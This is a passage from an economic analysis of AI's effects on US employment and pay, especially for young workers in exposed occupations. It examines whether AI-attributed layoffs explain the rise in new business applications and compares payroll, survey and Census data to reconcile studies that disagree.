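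| Industries | ADP payrolls | Government survey |
|---|---|---|
| All | −13.2 | −2.2 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |

The government figure for all industries could be due to chance, but the government survey and ADP agree closely on office jobs. Most of the disagreement comes from schools, hospitals and government, where the survey shows AI-exposed jobs for young people growing much faster than other jobs. Part of that may be an artefact of a 2024 change in how the Census Bureau weights the answers. Using the unweighted answers increases the overall gap from 2.2 to 4.7 points, still far below ADP's.

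So the 19% shortfall shouldn't be applied to all young Americans in exposed occupations. The evidence for it is strongest in the office industries, where AI tools are also most obviously useful.

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, looks more broadly at whether the mix of occupations is changing unusually fast. It measures the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore an earlier mix. For example, if the number of workers out of every 100 goes from 30 to 27 in offices, from 40 to 42 in services and from 30 to 31 in trades, three would have to change occupation, so the mix has changed by 3%. The lab compares the changes since ChatGPT's release with those during earlier waves of technology.

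In October 2025 the lab concluded that the wider labour market had not experienced "a discernible disruption", as quoted in TechRepublic's *Study*. Its analysis of 14 October 2026 again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). AI is therefore unlikely to have rapidly transformed the whole labour market so far.

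A measure of the whole labour market could show no effect without contradicting the Stanford result, because young workers in exposed occupations are a small group. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. A 19% shortfall among that 57% amounts to only about 1% of all workers in the sample, which a broad measure could easily miss.

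### New graduates

Two studies of recent graduates, both published in September 2026, seem to disagree. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points for graduates of the most AI-exposed majors, and their earnings fell by 13%. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026.

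Fairlie and Wu used the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. They compared recent graduates with those of earlier summers, with older graduates and with young people without a degree. If high interest rates or weak demand had hurt all young people, the comparison with non-graduates would remove much of that effect. Including people who wanted a job but weren't officially looking added nearly two percentage points to the graduates' unemployment rate, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

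Both results could be right. A computer science graduate might take a $45,000 job managing a shop when she would otherwise have earned $70,000 as a junior programmer. She doesn't count as unemployed, but her earnings are 36% lower. The Census study attributes part of the fall in earnings to moves into lower-paying industries. Graduates who stay at university and aren't looking for work don't count as unemployed either.

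Fairlie and Wu also covered all recent graduates, including nurses and teachers, while the Census figures are for the most exposed majors. When they looked at exposure by occupation, they found some evidence that unemployment was related to remote work but reported none for AI. But the survey bases an unemployed person's occupation on their last job, so this test provides little information about graduates who have never had one.

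### Jobs or pay

Employers that need less of a certain kind of work could also pay less for it. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a report for the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They calculated that real wage growth was 6.7% lower after 2023 in occupations where people used Claude heavily, but they detected no effect on employment.

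Their method compares the change in heavily exposed occupations with the change in other occupations over the same years. An interest-rate rise that hit every occupation equally would cancel out, but one that hit office work harder would look like an effect of AI. The same caution applies to Apollo's estimate of $28 billion in lost annual income for 5.8 million workers, about $4,800 each.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost the reverse, a gap in young people's employment and little difference in pay. Age explains some of the conflict. Apollo's employment result covers workers of all ages, and the Stanford study didn't find much of an effect across all ages either. The conflict over pay is more real. ADP's figures cover only base salary, so they would not show cuts to bonuses, overtime or commissions. They would also miss the programmer who became a shop manager, because neither job's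 pay has changed.

### How AI could add jobs

AI can also raise employment in an exposed occupation if lower costs bring in enough extra work. Suppose a tool lets each developer at a software company produce 25% more. The company then needs 20% fewer developers for the same amount of software. If it lowers its prices and gets 10% more orders, it still needs 12% fewer developers than before. With 25% more orders it needs the same number as before, and with 40% more orders it needs 12% more developers.

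Experienced workers may already be benefiting. In the ADP data, employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10% between late 2022 and June 2026. For workers aged 41 to 49, growth was slightly stronger in occupations where people tend to work with Claude rather than hand tasks over to it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace knowledge from textbooks and manuals more easily than knowledge from years of practice. For example, a lawyer who gets a quick first draft from AI still needs experience to find its mistakes, but the time saved may allow the lawyer to take on more clients.

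New kinds of work also add jobs. In the YouGov survey, about 6% of workers said they had found a job that didn't exist before AI, twice the share who said they had lost a job to AI. About 9% attributed a promotion or other advancement to AI. These are workers' own judgements. Some of the new jobs, such as labelling data for AI companies, may also be temporary or pay less than the jobs they replaced.

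### Call centres

Call centre employment is less likely to grow, because customers won't phone their bank more often if answering calls becomes cheaper. Revelio Labs (2026), a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that employment in the industry was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

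Moving jobs abroad can't explain the figure, because it is global. A company that moves call-centre jobs from Ohio to Manila leaves the world total unchanged. Weak demand, better apps or AI could explain it. At Barclays, for instance, technology of all kinds had reduced call volumes by 10% in a year.

A fall of 5.3% over more than two years wouldn't require many layoffs either. If only 10% of call-centre workers left each year, employers could reduce employment by that much by leaving about a quarter of the vacancies unfilled. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved on went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Most of them would count as employed in a household survey, so little of this loss would appear in unemployment figures.

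### Where the studies conflict

None of these studies found large job losses across the economy. Those that separated hiring from departures mostly found weaker hiring rather than more departures, though California may be an exception. Many of the remaining disagreements exist because the researchers measured different things.

| Comparison | Disagreement | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Yale Budget Lab | A large gap for some young workers, or no clear effect | Question: one group or the whole labour market |
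| ADP payrolls, government household survey | A gap of 13.2 points or 2.2 points | Data: coverage and survey weights |
| *Graduating into Disruption*, Fairlie and Wu | Worse outcomes for exposed graduates, or no rise in unemployment | Question: earnings and employment of some, or unemployment of all |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Edlich and Slok | AI affects jobs or pay | Both: different ages and measures of pay |
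| Kaymak, Hyman and colleagues | Longer job searches or more layoffs | Data: national or Californian |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Google economists | AI or interest rates | Period for 2023, interpretation since then |

The argument over causes is the hardest to settle, because AI exposure overlaps with education, remote work and office jobs in general. Another year of the same payroll data would show whether the gap is still growing, but not why. Comparing similar employers that did and didn't adopt AI would help, but the Stanford economists can't do that because ADP's records don't identify the firms. Even with that information, adopters may differ from other employers in other ways, such as growing faster. The economists found that the fall for the most exposed young workers was steepest, at about 19%, in the states that use Claude most. But those states may also have more technology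 companies, which could explain the steeper fall.

ADP's sample also includes few firms with fewer than ten employees. If young people who would once have joined large companies now work at small new ones, some of the jobs that appear to be lost have moved to firms outside the sample.

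## The rise in new business filings

Some people who lost jobs in cuts attributed to AI may have started their own businesses. IBTimes UK's *Artificial Intelligence Is Now the Top Reason for Layoffs*, published on 17 October 2026, reported 120,136 such cuts through September alongside a 15% rise in business applications, and suggested that AI may also help people who want to work for themselves. Both figures are accurate, but they don't show that the people who lost jobs filed the applications.

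Other articles linked layoffs to new businesses more firmly. Garekar (2026) makes the claim in its headline, *AI-linked layoffs in US spark new wave of one-person start-ups*, and a February headline from BenefitsPRO (2026) made the same claim about layoffs in general. Some of the enthusiasm comes from businesses that profit from new founders. For example, a promotional article on VentureBeat credits January's layoffs with creating a new class of entrepreneur while advertising a service that handles the paperwork for setting up a company.

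### What counts as a business application

A business application is a request to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for an employer identification number, a tax number for businesses. The Census Bureau counts these requests every month, leaving out those for trusts, estates and a few other purposes. Applicants don't have to employ anybody. Some already run a business and need the number to open a bank account for it or change its legal form. A freelancer without employees can usually use a Social Security number instead, so a laid-off designer could work for herself for years without being counted.

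The bureau separates out "high-propensity" applications, which more often lead to hiring. Under the definition in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, June 2026* (2026), an application belongs in this group if it meets any of four conditions:

- it comes from a corporation
- the applicant is hiring employees
- the applicant gives a date for paying the first wages
- the business is in one of certain industries, such as restaurants, legal services and parts of construction and health care

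Suppose a software company lays off a programmer, a lawyer and an office manager. The programmer forms a one-person limited liability company to write code for clients, and the application counts as ordinary. The lawyer opens a solo practice, and her application counts as high-propensity because of its industry, even if she never hires anyone. The office manager opens a café and plans to pay wages from March, so his application counts as both high-propensity and "with planned wages".

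In June 2026 the bureau counted 531,423 applications, of which 149,714 (28%) were high-propensity and 35,695 (7%) had planned wages. It projected that 29,741 would become employers within four quarters and 41,042 within eight.

| Month of application | Applications | Projected employers within four quarters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 425,698 | 30,754 | 7.2% |
| August 2025 | 473,679 | 28,725 | 6.1% |
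| February 2026 | 496,443 | 28,994 | 5.8% |
| June 2026 | 531,423 | 29,741 | 5.6% |
| July 2026 | 578,926 | 29,959 | 5.2% |
| October 2026 | 501,609 | 27,867 | 5.6% |

July 2026 had 36% more applications than the U.S. Census Bureau (2022) reported for July 2022, but slightly fewer projected employers. The comparison is rough because the table uses the figures as first published, and the bureau has since revised its data. Still, the comparison makes it less likely that new firms have absorbed many of the young workers missing from large companies' payrolls.

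The projections come from a statistical model, and the bureau has payroll records only for people who applied by December 2022. If that delay stays the same, the records for 2026 applicants won't be complete until about 2030. The projections could be too high if AI lets founders manage without staff they would once have hired, or too low if it helps some one-person firms grow until they need employees.

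### Most of the rise came before 2026

Finder's *New business statistics* gives 4,724,869 business applications for January to September 2026, up 15.5% from 4,091,244 a year earlier. The table compares the two years in more detail, mainly using figures from *Business Applications* on FRED, the St. Louis Fed's economic database. Two of the 2026 figures were calculated: September's from October's figure and its 6.0% fall from the month before, and August's by subtracting the other months from Finder's total.

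| Period | 2025 | 2026 | Change | AI-attributed cuts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March, monthly average | 424,447 | 505,706 | +19% | 9,215 |
| April | 451,009 | 506,807 | +12% | 21,490 |
| May | 449,117 | 528,929 | +18% | 38,579 |
| June | 459,675 | 535,690 | +17% | 14,029 |
| July | 472,000 | 578,926 | +23% | 10,970 |
| August | 478,074 | About 524,000 | +10% | 3,462 |
| September | 510,794 | About 534,000 | +4% | 3,961 |
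| October | 498,416 | 501,609 | +1% | 1,265 |

By October the increase over the previous year had almost disappeared. Applications had climbed steeply during 2025 and then mostly levelled off, so year-over-year growth in early 2026 looks strong partly because early 2025 was weak. Applications averaged 510,206 a month in the last quarter of 2025, according to FRED, and about 525,000 a month from January to September 2026. About four-fifths of the rise between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026 had therefore happened before 2026 began.

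AI-attributed job cuts came too late to explain most of the rise in new business applications. Monthly applications rose from 385,555 in January 2025 to 513,819 in September, according to *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month* (Duprey, 2026). In those nine months, employers attributed only 17,375 announced cuts to AI. If layoffs contributed to the rise, the federal government's large cuts in early 2025 fit the timing better.

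Business applications averaged 292,344 a month in 2018 and 2019, and Duprey puts the average since January 2025 about 70% higher. The 2021 average was about 451,000 a month, based on annual totals from FRED, so nearly four-fifths of that increase had happened by 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Applications then fell by 6% in 2022, rose by 8% in 2023, fell by 5% in 2024 and rose by 8% in 2025. Something in the pandemic raised the number of applications, and it has not returned to its earlier level.

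### If every worker had filed

The AI-attributed cuts announced through September covered 120,136 positions. If all of those positions had belonged to American workers who had already left, and each worker had filed one business application, they would account for 2.5% of the 4,724,869 applications filed in those nine months.

Applications rose by 633,625 over 2025, and the 120,136 workers equal a larger share of that increase, 19%. Finder's total for 2025 predates a revision, and Duprey's averages suggest that the revised total is slightly higher. If so, the increase would be about 14% instead of 15.5%, and the workers would equal just over 20% of it.

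This estimate is still a little high, because workers in the AI-attributed cuts of 2025 could have filed too. AI-attributed cuts grew by 102,761 between the two periods. If every worker cut in each period had filed an application, the additional workers would account for 16% of the increase in applications.

| Workers who file one application | Applications | Share of all applications | Share of the increase |
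|---|---|---|---|
| All | 120,136 | 2.5% | 19% |
| One in four | 30,034 | 0.6% | 5% |
| One in ten | 12,014 | 0.3% | 2% |

The real contribution of layoffs to the increase must be far below the figure in the first row, because not all the announced positions were US layoffs, and many of the people who lost a job will have looked for another one. The figure isn't strictly a maximum, since one person can file several applications, but each worker would have had to file more than five to produce the whole increase.

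Layoffs in general don't explain the increase either. Employers announced about 39% fewer cuts in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier, and the official layoff rate stayed low. A larger share of laid-off people may have started businesses, but the number of laid-off people didn't rise.

The July figures are the strongest evidence for a link between AI-attributed job cuts and new business filings. Applications rose by about 43,000 from June, two months after those cuts peaked, and a laid-off worker might take roughly that long to set up a company. However, the increase was larger than May's entire total of 38,579 AI-attributed cuts, which probably included all the cuts in PayPal's multi-year plan. The projected number of new employers rose by only about 200.

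A separate count suggests that part of the July jump didn't come from new companies. Pacific Coast Business Times' *Vital signs* (2026) reported that Registered Agents, a firm that sells company-formation services, counted 553,918 new businesses that month, 6% more than in July 2025. Applications for tax numbers rose 23% over the same period. Some of the additional applicants may have been sole traders or owners of existing companies.

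### Cheaper start-ups and online shops

AI could increase the number of new businesses even if nobody lost a job. The trading firm Citadel Securities argued in a July research note that AI lowers the revenue a business needs before it can pay for specialist work. PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs* (2026) describes the argument that a founder who once needed separate people for accounting, marketing, customer service and compliance can now cover all four with a much smaller team.

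Suppose a woman wants to sell maths lessons online and expects to earn $40,000 in the first year. If a website, advertising and bookkeeping cost $25,000, she would keep $15,000 and probably wouldn't start. If AI tools cut those costs to $5,000, she would keep $35,000, and the business might be worth trying. She would file a business application whether she had just been laid off, wanted to leave her job or planned to teach only at weekends.

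Citadel also found that applications had grown most in the sectors most exposed to AI, and PYMNTS puts the overall rise since ChatGPT's release at 24%. That figure must include 2026 data, since annual applications rose only 11% between 2022 and 2025. PYMNTS also cites Medvi, a telehealth company that its founder started at home with $20,000 and no employees. It had sales of $401 million in its first full year. Medvi shows how much a tiny firm can now sell, but we can't infer much from such an outlier about half a million applicants a month.

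The industry figures for the first half of 2026 partly support the argument. The January numbers below were calculated by reversing the February percentage changes reported in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, February 2026* (2026).

| Industry | January 2026 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | About 109,400 | 97,096 | −11% |
| Professional services | About 71,400 | 82,990 | +16% |
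| Construction | About 46,300 | 48,933 | +6% |
| Transport and warehousing | About 37,600 | 34,512 | −8% |
| Administrative and support services | About 36,200 | 36,909 | +2% |
| Finance and insurance | About 19,400 | 19,512 | 0% |
| Information | About 10,800 | 12,999 | +20% |

Total applications hardly changed over those months, but applications in professional services and information grew. These industries include consultants, software firms and publishers, whose work AI can speed up. A laid-off programmer or product manager would also be most likely to start a business in these industries, so the pattern fits both explanations. Finance is also exposed to AI, but applications there were flat.

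Regional figures offer little support for the layoff explanation. From February to June, applications rose by 8.5% in both the Midwest and the West, where many of the technology companies that cut jobs in the spring are based. They rose by about 6% in the Northeast and the South. This is a weak test, since people who lost their jobs in late May may not have filed by the end of June.

Retail applications show how much the total can move for reasons unrelated to layoffs. They fell by about 32,500, or nearly 30%, between January and February, which was more than the fall in all applications combined. Many retail applicants probably sell online. The bureau dropped internet sales from its high-propensity series in January 2026 after reviewing which kinds of applicants become employers, so it presumably expects few of these sellers to hire.

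Changes to tax and registration rules can also produce applications. If an online marketplace began requiring sellers to have a business tax number, thousands might apply in the same month without changing what they do. The bureau mentions one IRS change, from 2019, which stopped companies from using their existing numbers to apply for more, but it can't tell how that affected the count. No rule change in 2025 or 2026 is an obvious cause of the recent rise, though a rule change could cause sudden swings like those in retail.

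Duprey thinks the most likely reason for the boom is AI combined with anxiety. Consumer sentiment was very low in October, but unemployment was only 4.1%, which suggests to Duprey that people with jobs were building a second income in case they needed it. This is plausible and would explain why so few applicants plan to hire. But AI didn't start the move towards one-person businesses, though it may have sped it up. Applications with planned wages were already a small minority before 2026, and the share of applicants expected to become employers had fallen to 7.2% by July 2022, compared with an average of 10.2% since 2005.

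### Following laid-off workers into business

The evidence about individuals is mostly anecdotal. *From employees to entrepreneurs* (Hanford-Ostmann and Liebergen, 2026) describes Keiontae Bell, who left corporate banking to start a mobile tailoring business. Bell's story does not involve an employer replacing a banker with AI. Even a large collection of such stories would leave out people who were laid off and found another job.

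No study seems to have tracked whether workers who lost their jobs in 2026 cuts attributed to AI went on to start businesses. The Census Bureau's business application data would be hard to use for this because the bureau doesn't receive the part of the form where applicants must give a responsible person's name and Social Security or taxpayer number.

The IRS has records of who applies for a business tax number, along with the wage records that employers file for their staff. Researchers with access to both could count how many of the people who left Block or Meta in the months after the layoffs applied for a number within a year. Because some programmers start businesses every year, they would need a comparison group, such as people in the same occupations at companies that made no cuts. Adding workers from layoffs that employers blamed on weak sales would show whether workers apply at a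 different rate when employers blame AI.

Tax records can show whether a new business earns enough to replace a salary only after its owner files a return. The monthly household survey provides data sooner. Its interviewers ask the same people several times over 16 months whether they work for an employer or for themselves, so the results could show whether people who lose a job are turning to self-employment more often than before. The survey has no question about whether AI was the reason for a job loss, and its sample includes few recently laid-off people.
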